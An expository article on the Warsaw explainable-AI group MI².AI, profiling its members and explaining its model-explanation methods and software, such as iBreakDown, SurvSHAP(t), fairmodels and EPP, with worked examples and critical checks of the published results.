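# The researchers and alumni of MI².AI, Warsaw's explainable AI group

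## The Warsaw group, its people and the problem they work on

MI².AI (pronounced "M-I-square") is a research group in Warsaw that develops methods and software for explaining and checking predictive models. A predictive model is a program that uses patterns in past data to estimate something unknown, such as a patient's risk or whether a borrower will repay. Przemysław Biecek, who studied software engineering and mathematical statistics, formed the group in 2016 and leads it.

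The group works at the Warsaw University of Technology's Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science and the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Mechanics, according to the technical university's catalogue of research teams, *Zespoły badawcze Politechniki Warszawskiej*. Biecek worked at both universities before the group existed. He joined the University of Warsaw in 2008 and the technical university in 2014, according to his résumé, *Wykaz opublikowanych prac naukowych, osiągnięć dydaktycznych* (Biecek, 2022).

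Biecek has given two founding dates for the group. He dates it to 2016 on its staff page, *The Team*, but on his author page at the e-book publisher Leanpub, *Przemysław Biecek*, he writes that he set up "MI2-DataLab", a name the group used for some years, in 2017. A recruitment notice dated 17 December 2016, MI^2's *Call for collaborators for the MLGenSig project*, supports the earlier date, since it carries the group's name and lists Biecek as leader.

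### Who does the work

That notice also gives a good idea of how the group runs. The project was in cancer genetics, and its possible inputs included about two million genetic variants. It offered places to one doctoral student, at about 3,000 złoty a month for three years, and two master's students, at about 1,000 złoty a month. The master's students' "primary role" was to develop and maintain machine learning methods as packages in R, a programming language for statistics, or as Python libraries.

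Students have made up most of the group ever since. On an early project page, MI2DataLab described its people as mostly master's and doctoral students. Of the 21 members on *The Team*, 16 are students: eight doctoral, seven master's and one bachelor's. Of the 29 alumni, 16 are listed with only a bachelor's degree. This is partly deliberate, since Biecek writes that he prefers to teach through projects and tries to involve students in research. In its job advertisement, *Open Positions*, the group asks for fluency in Python, R or Julia and for people who want to build tools with real impact "(not yet another paper)". Some of the projects it offered for 2023 took a fifth of a working week, and it suggested one of them as a master's thesis.

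The staff page is a poor guide to people's current status. It still lists Katarzyna Woźnica, Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik and Katarzyna Kobylińska as doctoral students, though all three completed their doctorates in 2025, according to Biecek's personal site, *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*. It does not list Mateusz Staniak, who wrote some of the group's earliest explanation software. Most alumni, including Alicja Gosiewska and Szymon Maksymiuk, have no profile there. Gosiewska's field is explainable AI for tabular and sequential data, according to AIhub's *Alicja Gosiewska*. Maksymiuk was a research software engineer at the technical university, according to his useR! 2024 conference profile, *Szymon Maksymiuk*.

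These people often worked on each other's projects. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) thank Hubert Baniecki for the interactive plots in the accompanying software, and Staniak, Kobylińska, Anna Kozak and Woźnica for discussions. Gosiewska and the five people thanked make up six of the eleven people in the table below.

Most of the works in the table come from the group's annotated publication list, *Papers*. The earliest is Staniak and Biecek (2018), *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*. Maksymiuk's entry is *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review he wrote with Gosiewska and Biecek. Nearly all the works have several authors, so the person in a given row usually wrote the work with others.

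| Name | Main subject | Representative work |
|---|---|---|
| Hubert Baniecki | How people can manipulate explanations, and how to evaluate them | *dalex*, a Python package for explaining models and checking their fairness (2021) |
| Alicja Gosiewska | Explaining models of tabular data | Gosiewska and Biecek, on features that act together (2019) |
| Anna Kozak | Explainable models, data visualisation, teaching | "Simpler is better", on using a complex model to build a simple one (2021) |
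| Mateusz Krzyziński | Explaining models of the time until an event | SurvSHAP(t), an explanation that changes over time (2023) |
| Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik (earlier papers signed Hryniewska) | Deep learning on medical images | LIMEcraft, which lets a user choose the image regions to examine (2022) |
| Katarzyna Woźnica | Automated machine learning, above all the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) | Consolidated learning, a way to reuse good settings across similar tasks (2023) |
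| Mateusz Staniak | Explaining single predictions | Staniak and Biecek, on two R packages (2018) |
| Szymon Maksymiuk | Research software in R | *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) |
| Mikołaj Spytek | Explaining models of the time until an event | *survex*, a package for such models (2023) |
| Jakub Wiśniewski | Bias and fairness | *fairmodels*, an R package for finding and reducing bias (2022) |
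| Katarzyna Kobylińska | Explaining models of tabular data, with medical uses | Doctoral thesis on that subject (2025) |

### Checking a model from outside

A fairness package, a tool for medical images and a thesis on tabular data all deal with black-box models, which are predictive models whose inner workings are too complex to read directly. A person can easily read a regression with five coefficients, but Staniak and Biecek point out that with the methods that tend to win prediction competitions, a single random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote or average) or neural network may have thousands of parameters, and a person learns very little by looking at them.

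Even when a model predicts well on data it has not seen, it is worth examining how it makes its predictions, because it may rely on irrelevant features. Staniak and Biecek illustrate this with a case from earlier research, in which two classifiers had to decide whether a text was about Christianity or atheism. The one with the better test score often relied on irrelevant words, such as prepositions. Explanations of individual predictions revealed this, but the test score could not, presumably because the test texts contained the same accidental patterns.

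Biecek made the broader complaint in *Zbudować więź ze sztuczną inteligencją* ("Building a bond with artificial intelligence"), a Politechnika Warszawska interview from the COVID-19 pandemic. He said data and computing power had grown so fast that people now had the models but did not yet know how to validate and verify them. He gave the example of small loans, where banks increasingly leave decisions to an algorithm without a banker's review, and young applicants often lose out because they have no credit history. In MI2DataLab's *xLungs*, a notice for its research projects, the group also attributes problems with model replication and quality to poor understanding of complex models and poor automation.

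If nobody can read the model, the remaining option is to feed it inputs, record the outputs and look for regularities. A model-agnostic explanation uses only those inputs and outputs, so it works for any type of model. An auditor can put a neural network and a random forest through the same procedure and compare the results without seeing the code of either. But the explanation depends on which inputs the auditor chooses, and this choice causes a surprising share of the difficulties.

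Partial dependence, one of the simplest such methods, is a curve that shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. Kozak's tutorial series *BASIC XAI with DALEX* teaches it as a way to explore a model as a whole. To get the curve for age, one takes every row of the data, overwrites the age with 20, averages the model's predictions, and then repeats this with 21, 22 and so on. If age is correlated with other features, some of the overwritten rows will describe unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old with forty years of employment, and the average will include the model's predictions for them.

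A loan applicant wants to know about one decision, and an average curve is of little use for that. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, generates artificial cases similar to the one being explained and collects the black-box model's predictions for them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those predictions, giving more weight to cases closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation.

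Attributions are another way to answer the same question. Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski's textbook, *Explanatory Model Analysis*, takes the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is its attribution. An explanation is additive when it has one attribution per feature and the attributions add up to the whole difference. LIME's coefficients need not add up to this difference and, as Gosiewska and Biecek note, show only relative importance.

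For a linear model, the sharing is easy. If feature *i* has coefficient β*ᵢ*, Staniak and Biecek set its attribution to (x*ᵢ* − x̄*ᵢ*)β*ᵢ*, where x̄*ᵢ* is the feature's average. Without the subtraction, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would change temperature's attribution, although the model's predictions would stay the same.

For other models, one has to reveal the features of the case one at a time and watch the average prediction move. Write v(S) for the average prediction when the features in the set S have the values of the case in question and all the others vary as they do in the data. With nothing revealed, v is the overall average. With everything revealed, it is the prediction itself. If the features in S are already known, revealing feature *i* contributes

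v(S together with *i*) − v(S).

A drawback of Gosiewska and Biecek's definition is that a feature's contribution can depend on which features came before it.

### A model with two features

In the model f = x₁·x₂, x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Only one of the four combinations gives a prediction of 1, so the average prediction is 0.25. The case to explain is (1,1), where the prediction is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.75 to divide between x₁ and x₂.

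If x₁ = 1 is revealed first, the prediction depends on x₂ alone and its average rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so x₁ gets 0.25. Revealing x₂ then raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, so x₂ gets 0.5. In the reverse order, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.25.

| Order | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x₂ first | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of both orders | 0.375 | 0.375 |

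The contributions of x₁ and x₂ add up to the full 0.75 in both orders, but each order gives one variable twice the contribution of the other. The model is symmetric in x₁ and x₂, so there is no reason in the model to prefer either order.

The last row of the table holds the Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its attribution averaged over every order in which one could reveal the features. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players, and the best-known explanation method to use it is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Textbooks usually give a formula that sums over sets of features instead, and Gosiewska and Biecek prove that the two definitions are equivalent. For *p* features, the formula gives each set S the weight |S|!(*p* − |S| − 1)!/*p*!. This weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before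 the one of interest, because there are |S|! ways to arrange those before it and (*p* − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after. The number of orders grows quickly, to 3,628,800 for ten features, so for larger models one can average over a random sample of orders.

Averaging makes the result fair to both features, but it does not remove the interaction that made the orders disagree. An interaction is a part of the prediction that depends on both features together. Gosiewska and Biecek measure it by taking what the pair contributes and subtracting what each feature contributes when revealed first, which here gives 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. The Shapley values include half of this amount, 0.125, in each feature's contribution, so the interaction is no longer visible.

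A second model, g = 0.75(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5, has no interaction between x₁ and x₂. Like f, it has an average of 0.25, a prediction of 1 for (1,1), and Shapley values of 0.375 each at that point, so someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell f from g. But if x₂ changes to 0, f drops to 0, while g drops only to 0.25. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would happen if one fact about them were different could therefore get the wrong idea from correct Shapley values.

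Partial dependence has a similar problem with f. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the prediction when x₂ is 0 and moves it from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 1. Partial dependence shows only the average prediction, which rises from 0 to 0.5 and suggests a moderate effect.

A chapter of the group's textbook, *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, shows the same pattern in real data on male passengers on the Titanic. Overall, 20.5% survived, compared with 13.5% in second class, 40.7% of boys up to 16, and 91.7% of boys in second class. If class is considered first, being in second class appears to lower a boy's chance of survival by 7 percentage points, and his age then raises it by 78.2. If age is considered first, it raises his chance by 20.2 points, and being in second class raises it by another 51. The order therefore changes even the sign of the effect of class. Adding the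 two separate effects to the average would predict 33.7% survival for these boys, which leaves an interaction of 58 points (the chapter gives 57 because of a one-digit error). The exact size is unreliable because there were only twelve boys in second class, of whom eleven survived. Still, 22 of the 69 boys in the other classes survived, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

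All these calculations assume that a model returns a single number. A survival model returns a curve showing the probability, at each point in time, that an event has not yet happened. The event can be death or, as in one study on the group's *Papers* list, discharge from hospital. In that study, Baniecki and colleagues used survival models to predict how long patients would stay, working from 1,235 X-ray images with radiology reports. A finding on an X-ray might matter a great deal for whether a patient goes home this week but hardly at all for whether they are still there in a month. A single attribution per feature cannot show this change over time, so the attribution has to be a curve as well.

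## How their explanation methods and software work

Staniak and Biecek's two R packages from 2018, live and breakDown, explain single predictions in different ways. live is a variant of LIME for models that predict quantities. It creates artificial cases by copying the case being explained and replacing one feature's value in each copy with a random one from the data. It then fits a simple model to these copies, which can be a linear regression or a decision tree. live keeps the original features instead of turning them into yes-or-no inputs as LIME does, and it gives every copy equal weight.

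### Break Down and the order of features

breakDown fits no second model. It reveals the features of the case one at a time, as in the two-feature example above, but it picks a single order, whereas Shapley values average over all of them. The "step-up" version goes like this:

1. Start from the model's average prediction over the data.
2. For each feature not yet revealed, overwrite that feature in every row with the case's value, keep the features already revealed, and average the predictions.
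3. Reveal the feature that takes the average furthest from the starting point. Its attribution is the change from the previous average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no features remain.

With ten features, this takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 averages, while exact Shapley values require 1,024, one for each set of features. A "step-down" version starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time, always choosing the one that changes the prediction least.

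Staniak and Biecek try this on a model that predicts the quality of Portuguese wines from 11 chemical properties. For one wine the model predicts 5.03, against an average of 5.61. Low alcohol accounts for −0.32 of the difference and volatile acidity for −0.19. Citric acid has the third-largest effect, +0.14, but comes last in the order because it moves the average prediction back towards its starting value. The Shapley values are similar for most features, but sulphates get −0.19 instead of −0.07.

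The method's weakness is that its attributions depend on the order of the features. In the model f = x₁·x₂, step 3 is a tie, and whichever feature is chosen gets the smaller attribution. In the step-down version, the chosen feature gets the larger one. Staniak and Biecek warn that none of the methods they compare, including their own, will work well for models with heavy interactions.

### Finding interactions

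Gosiewska and Biecek designed iBreakDown to fix this by letting a pair of features share one attribution. The algorithm calculates the separate effect of each feature and the interaction of each pair, as in the previous section, and ranks them all in one list by absolute value, largest first. It then goes down the list to set the order, adding a pair only if neither of its features already has a place. It reveals the features in that order, with paired features revealed together.

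In f, the two separate effects and the interaction are all 0.25, so the result again depends on how the program breaks ties. If the pair comes first, the explanation is a single attribution of 0.75. If x₁ comes first, the pair is excluded, and the attributions are 0.25 and 0.5, as before.

A small change in the data can determine whether iBreakDown reports an interaction, even when the model stays the same. If each feature equals 1 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, the separate effects are 0.24 each and the interaction is 0.36, so the pair comes first and gets the whole gap of 0.84. With probability 0.6, the separate effects are still 0.24 but the interaction is only 0.16, and the explanation contains no interaction. iBreakDown can therefore miss an interaction when the separate effects are larger.

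Gosiewska and Biecek demonstrate the method on a random forest trained on the Titanic data, which gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of survival. As with the survival rates in the previous section, the sign of Break Down's attribution for class depends on whether age comes before it. Being male comes first in both orders and gets −19 percentage points. iBreakDown combines age and class into one attribution of +53.5. Because the attributions must add up to about 55.6 points, this leaves only about +2 for being male, compared with −19 before. Pairing age with class therefore removes one dependence on order but not the others.

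They also use this case to show that different methods contradict each other. In their table, LIME and SHAP have opposite signs for all three features. But the LIME column shows being male as a large advantage and being two years old as a disadvantage, which is so odd that its signs may be reversed.

To find out how often additive explanations might mislead, Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 public datasets. They trained four models on each: a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which add up many small decision trees. Their trees had a maximum depth of 1, 2 or 3, and a depth of 1 should rule out interactions. They explained 50 cases per model and dataset, for a total of 5,600 explanations.

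They report that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but their own detailed tables add up to 2,036, or 36%:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction (out of 1,400) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, depth 1 | 205 | 15% |
| Gradient boosting, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Gradient boosting, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The 71% is closer to the share of model–dataset combinations with at least one such explanation, which is 73% (82 out of 112). More flexible models still produce more interactions, which supports their argument. But they overstate it when they conclude that "the majority" of explanations had interactions.

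The 205 interactions in depth-1 models more likely arise because these models add up effects on the log-odds scale. Converting the sum to a probability is nonlinear, which alone creates interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute them to correlations in the data, but that can't be right if the algorithm works as they describe, because its measure of interaction is zero for a truly additive model, however correlated the features are.

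### Toolkits for checking models

Gosiewska and Biecek (2018) presented *auditor*, an R package for finding where a model goes wrong, which explanations of what the model relies on do not show. It uses residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values, so it can handle any model that outputs a number. Their motivating example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give almost identical linear regressions but look very different when plotted. The package's 18 kinds of plot and 12 scores let users check whether errors follow a pattern, compare models, and find single observations with an outsized influence on the fit.

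By 2020 there were enough R packages for explainable AI that users needed a guide. Maksymiuk's *Landscape* review lists the methods each package offers, with example plots, to help users choose between them. For instance, iBreakDown also provides an interface for SHAP, and the rival package iml covers partial dependence, LIME and SHAP.

The group's Python package *dalex* puts many explanation methods behind one interface. Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues (2020) describe version 1.0, which builds on Biecek's earlier R package DALEX. The user wraps a model and its data in an "Explainer" object, and the same few commands then work on models from scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost or H2O. For a single prediction, they compute iBreakDown attributions or Shapley values. For the whole model, they compute partial dependence curves or measure how much performance drops when one feature's values are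 shuffled. The package also includes fairness checks and a live dashboard, Arena, for comparing models side by side.

The fairness checks have a counterpart in R. Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021), in *fairmodels*, compare a model's behaviour across groups, such as men and women, on five measures:

- the share of people who get the favourable prediction
- the share of those who deserve it who get it
- the share of those who do not deserve it who get it anyway
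- the share of favourable predictions that are correct
- overall accuracy

For each measure, the package divides one group's rate by the privileged group's rate. By default, the model passes if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. The lower limit comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, which covers only selection rates. Wiśniewski and Biecek extend the limit to the other measures, and users can change it.

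In their example on German credit data, a logistic regression passes four of the five checks and a random forest passes all five. However, they ran the checks on the training data, where a random forest makes very few mistakes about anyone, though they advise users to check a separate test set.

If a model fails, the package has five ways to reduce the bias. Three change the training data, for example by giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. The other two change the predictions, one by switching uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group and the other by setting a different cut-off for each group. Wiśniewski and Biecek concede that separate cut-offs could be unfair to similar people from different groups.

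A model usually cannot meet every standard of fairness at once. The researchers illustrate this with COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica expected people who did not reoffend to have the same chance of being wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, whatever their group. Northpointe, the developer, expected a flag to be equally reliable in every group. A model can satisfy both standards only in a few hypothetical cases.

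### Explanations that change over time

Survival models need the curves described at the end of the previous section. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, get them by calculating Shapley values separately at each point in time. Write S(t) for the predicted probability that the event has not happened by time t, and φₜ(*d*) for the attribution of feature *d* at that time. For every t, with *p* features,

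S(t) = average S(t) + φₜ(1) + φₜ(2) + … + φₜ(*p*).

If patients on average have a 60% chance of still being in hospital on day 5, and this patient's chance is 80%, the attributions for day 5 add up to 20 percentage points. The attributions for day 30 add up to the difference on that day. To rank the features, Krzyziński and colleagues take the absolute value of each feature's attribution curve and calculate the area under it.

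They first tested the method on 1,000 artificial cases with five features. The first feature's effect changed direction over time, the next three had constant effects and the fifth was pure noise. They used the method to explain two models fitted to these data. The Cox model, the standard statistical tool, assumes that a feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at all times. The random survival forest makes no such assumption. For the forest, the first feature's attribution was positive for more than 5% of the period and negative for more than 5% in 95% of cases. This never happened for the Cox model. The explanations therefore correctly showed that the forest could learn the change in direction and the Cox model could not.

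But the noise feature also changed sign in 48% of the forest's explanations, which Krzyziński and colleagues do not discuss when they describe the figures for the other features as low. Attributions close to zero can change sign by chance, so a user has to look at a curve's size as well as its direction.

The second test compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME, an earlier method that explains a prediction by fitting a Cox model around it. Both had to rank the features of a Cox model whose coefficients were known, a task that should have suited SurvLIME. SurvSHAP(t) still did better, with average rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.75 on two artificial datasets, compared with 0.76 and 0.45 for SurvLIME.

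Finally, they applied it to 299 heart-failure patients in Pakistan. For 260 of them, the most important feature in the forest's predictions was either ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) or serum creatinine (a marker of kidney function). This agrees with a separate measure of feature importance for the whole model. Krzyziński and colleagues note that the method inherits SHAP's problem with interactions, and that repeating the calculation for many time points makes it slow.

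survex brings such explanations to R users. Spytek, Krzyziński and colleagues (2023), in *survex*, designed it to work with any survival model and to show the importance and effect of each feature. A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), places SurvSHAP(t) among the other methods and separates it from one with a confusingly similar name. SurvSHAP, without the "(t)", leaves the original SHAP method as it is and uses it to describe groups of patients with similar predicted survival.

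### Interactions on a larger scale

Baniecki has more recently returned to interactions, working mostly with researchers in Germany. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) is a Python package for Shapley interactions, which give attributions to groups of features as well as to single ones. The user chooses the largest group size, *k*, and all the attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. With *k* = 1, they are ordinary Shapley values.

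With *k* = 2, the model f gets 0.25 for each feature and 0.25 for the pair. The model g from the previous section, which had the same Shapley values as f, gets 0.375, 0.375 and 0, so the two models now have different explanations.

With more than two features, the interaction of a pair can depend on what else is known. In the earlier notation, where v is the average prediction once certain features are known, the interaction given a set T of known features is

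v(T, *i*, *j*) − v(T, *i*) − v(T, *j*) + v(T).

iBreakDown ranks pairs by this quantity with T empty, while Shapley interactions average it over all possible sets T. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so most of the package consists of algorithms for estimating the result from a sample. Muschalik and colleagues compared these on 100 benchmark problems and found no overall winner. Methods based on regression did best at explaining single predictions. Methods that group the sets by size did best at working out how much each piece of training data is worth, where the size of a set matters more.

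Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, apply the idea to models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image. Their method, FIxLIP, hides some words and some patches of the image, records the new score, and repeats this many times. It then looks for the numbers *e* that best fit

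score ≈ *e*₀ + the sum of *eᵢ* + the sum of *eᵢⱼ*,

where the sums run over the visible words and patches and over pairs of them. Each word or patch stays visible with probability *p*, independently of the rest. This is what makes the results weighted Banzhaf interactions, named after another index from game theory, instead of Shapley interactions. A higher *p* keeps the inputs closer to normal images and captions, which matters because a model's response to a mostly blank image may say little about how it handles real ones.

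This independence also saves time because CLIP processes images and text separately. Pairing 1,000 masked images with 1,000 masked captions gives a million scores from only 2,000 runs. In practice, the model's computation became over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

If a user wants only one number per feature, the conversion adds *p* times each interaction to both features involved, so the total can exceed the true gap. For f, with *p* = 0.7, each feature gets 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.425, which gives a total of 0.85 when the true gap is 0.75.

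To test FIxLIP, the researchers combined four pictures into one image and named one to four of the objects in the text. A method scored well if it linked each word positively to its own picture and negatively to the others. As the number of named objects rose, the score for Shapley values fell from 0.70 to 0.37, while the score for FIxLIP with *p* = 0.7 went from 0.83 to 0.85. Shapley values were almost bound to do worse, since a single number per patch cannot show which word the patch belongs to. XCLIP, another interaction method, scored higher than FIxLIP when the text named two or more objects, reaching 0.92 with four. But XCLIP measures only links between words and patches, which is all this test rewards, and FIxLIP was better at predicting how the model's score changes as words and patches are removed. In one example, FIxLIP showed that the model had matched "doll", part of the caption,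 to an image patch with the word "dollar" on it.

The remaining obstacle is the number of model runs. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, reduce it by training a cheap stand-in. Their method, ProxySHAP, runs the original model on a sample of feature sets and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the results. Interactions are easy to calculate exactly for trees, because a leaf can only contribute to interactions between features on the path that leads to it. The method then relies on the identity

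interaction in the model = interaction in the stand-in + interaction in the stand-in's errors.

The first term on the right is exact, and the second is an estimate from the same sample. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than the previous best methods, often by orders of magnitude. Leaving out the second term often helps, because the estimate gets noisier as the number of features and the size of the groups grow, and it can add more error than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend including the second term mainly for problems with fewer than 30 features, or when the sample is very large.

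Many of the models in the tabular tests were tree-based, which could favour ProxySHAP's tree-based stand-in, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks. It also explained CLIP better than FIxLIP's original regression did with the same number of model runs. That comparison counted every image–caption pair as a separate run, so it did not account for the computation FIxLIP can save by processing images and captions separately. Adding the correction for the stand-in's errors made ProxySHAP about ten times slower in this comparison and did not improve the explanations.

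## Experiments on models and with users

Members of the group have also run experiments on how to rank models, simplify them and choose their settings. Most of these studies evaluate a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A chess rating for models

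A difference in AUC is hard to interpret. In two contests on the machine learning site Kaggle, one on marketing with top scores near 0.81 and one on fraud with top scores near 0.97, about 0.00008 separated second place from third. The gap in the fraud contest is six times larger as a share of the distance left to a perfect score. Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek (2020) use these contests in *Interpretable Meta-Score for Model Performance* to argue for a different score, Elo-based predictive power (EPP). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in 2022.

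Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. EPP treats models as the players. A round can be one split of a dataset into training and test parts, and the model with the better AUC on that split wins. If one model beats another with probability *p*, their scores β₁ and β₂ satisfy

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₁ − β₂,

which means that

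*p* = exp(β₁ − β₂) / (1 + exp(β₁ − β₂)).

A logistic regression on all the wins and losses estimates the scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Gosiewska and colleagues give these figures for four models on a dataset called ada_agnostic:

| Model | Average AUC | EPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.890 | 1.27 |
| Random forest | 0.888 | 1.08 |
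| Nearest neighbours | 0.816 | −7.52 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.812 | −5.91 |

Gradient boosting's EPP score is 0.19 points higher than the random forest's. Since exp(0.19) is about 1.21, its chance of winning is 1.21/2.21, or 55%. EPP and average AUC give different orders at the bottom of the ranking. Nearest neighbours has a higher average AUC than logistic regression, but logistic regression would beat it 83% of the time. This can happen when a model usually wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. EPP doesn't count the size of a win, so a few extreme results have less effect on the ranking, but someone who plans to use the model may care a great deal about an occasional heavy loss.

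The main test used 30 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and five algorithms with 400 random hyperparameter settings each. The researchers tested the resulting 2,000 models on 20 splits of every dataset, which produced 1.2 million AUC values and 60,000 EPP scores. A lead of about 0.002 in AUC corresponded to a 77% chance of beating the other model on one dataset and a 53% chance on another.

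One number per model cannot describe every pattern of results. If A beats B in two thirds of rounds, B beats C equally often and C beats A equally often, all three get the same score, and EPP predicts 50% for every pair. Gosiewska and colleagues therefore checked how well the scores reproduced the actual win rates. The fit was significantly worse than a perfect one in 21 of 33 rankings (elsewhere the article mentions 30 datasets). These counts are rough because the researchers also compared models across different splits, which allows up to 400 comparisons per pair from only 20 results per model. Such comparisons are not independent, and the researchers leave the effect of this dependence to future work.

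The scores also depend on which models are compared. Adding the same amount to every score changes no probabilities, so EPP sets zero at the average model by convention. Some of the logistic regressions in the test had such extreme settings that they did no better than guessing and lost to everything else. They lower the average, which raises the other models' scores. EPP also needs repeated rounds. In a contest with a single test set, like the two on Kaggle, the winner has won 100% of its rounds, so the formula gives it an infinite lead.

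In *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej mgr Katarzyny Woźnicy* (2024), his review of Woźnica's doctoral thesis, Przemysław Kazienko called EPP her most important achievement but asked whether the order of the comparisons matters. It can in chess, because each game changes the players' ratings by an amount that depends on both players' current ratings. According to the article, order doesn't affect EPP, since the regression uses all the results at once. Kazienko also pointed out that Elo is most useful when players improve or decline. Trained models do neither, so EPP loses little by not accounting for time.

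### Simple models with help from complex ones

The winner of such a ranking is often a black-box model. Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek's *Simpler is better* (2021) uses a black-box model to prepare the data for a model that people can read. ResponsibleML's *Simplify your model* (2021), a blog post about the method, which they call SAFE, describes roughly these steps:

1. Train a complex model on the original data.
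2. For each numerical feature, calculate the partial dependence curve and cut the feature into ranges at the points where the curve changes.
3. For each categorical feature, merge the categories that the complex model treats alike.
4. If necessary, drop some of the features.
5. Train a simple model, such as a logistic regression, on what remains.

In the post's example, the task is to predict which hotel guests will cancel. A random forest splits the week of arrival into five seasons, with the lowest chance of cancellation between weeks 22 and 39. It also reduces three types of deposit to two. A plain logistic regression has an AUC of 0.5 on the test data, which is no better than guessing, while one trained on the new features reaches 0.68. Separate seasons allow the regression to capture a dip in summer, which the plain version misses because its predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily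 through the year.

In *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, an earlier version of the work, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) tested SAFE on 30 OpenML datasets. They found no significant loss of AUC compared with the complex models (p = 0.119 for tuned gradient boosting). But their test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated groups, although both come from the same datasets. AUC ranges from about 0.5 to 1 across datasets, and this variation hides smaller differences between the methods.

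Comparing the averages in their table dataset by dataset leads to a different conclusion. To two decimal places, logistic regression with SAFE features does worse than tuned gradient boosting on 22 datasets, equally well on eight and better on none. Such a one-sided result would be very unlikely by chance. Still, the median gap is only 0.01, and the gap is at most 0.02 on 20 of the 30 datasets. A few large gaps raise the average to 0.04.

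| Dataset | Plain logistic regression | Tuned gradient boosting | Logistic regression with SAFE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| phoneme | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| credit-g | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

SAFE did better than plain logistic regression on nine datasets, the same on six and worse on 15. It helped most on datasets such as electricity and phoneme, where plain logistic regression is far behind. On tic-tac-toe, the original features are enough for a perfect score, so SAFE must have lost information when it merged categories.

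SAFE also transforms one feature at a time, so it cannot transfer interactions between features to the simpler model. In monks-problems-1, an artificial dataset, the answer depends partly on whether two features are equal. A support vector machine, another type of complex model, scores 1.00 on this dataset, but a logistic regression with the features SAFE extracts from it scores 0.71. Gosiewska and Biecek list interactions as future work.

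They also question the "common myth" that complex models outperform linear ones. On 14 of the 30 datasets, plain logistic regression did at least as well as tuned gradient boosting. However, every tree in their boosted models had a single split, so these models could learn hardly any interactions, which are a large part of why complex models are useful.

The gain in readability is clearer. On one split of the German credit data, SAFE cut the number of coefficients in the logistic regression from 49 to 25. The coefficient for loans of more than 30 months is 1.11, so the odds (apparently of being a bad risk) are about three times those for loans of up to 12 months. A loan officer can check this kind of statement. AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.79 on this split, but over all ten splits it was slightly lower with SAFE, as the table shows.

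### Reusing hyperparameters

Tuning a model means training it many times with different hyperparameters. In *Consolidated learning*, Woźnica, Trafas and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to reduce this work when someone builds many similar models. They take a portfolio, an ordered list of settings that did well on earlier tasks, and try each in turn on the new task. In consolidated learning, the earlier tasks come from the same field as the new one and share features with it.

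They tested this on MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. From 34,925 patients, they created 12 tasks, each predicting one diagnosis, such as diabetes or heart failure, from 172 variables. They always used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, with 1,000 random combinations of eight hyperparameters. To tune the model for one diagnosis, they built a portfolio from the other 11. They also divided the patients into two groups, then built the portfolio on one and tested it on the other.

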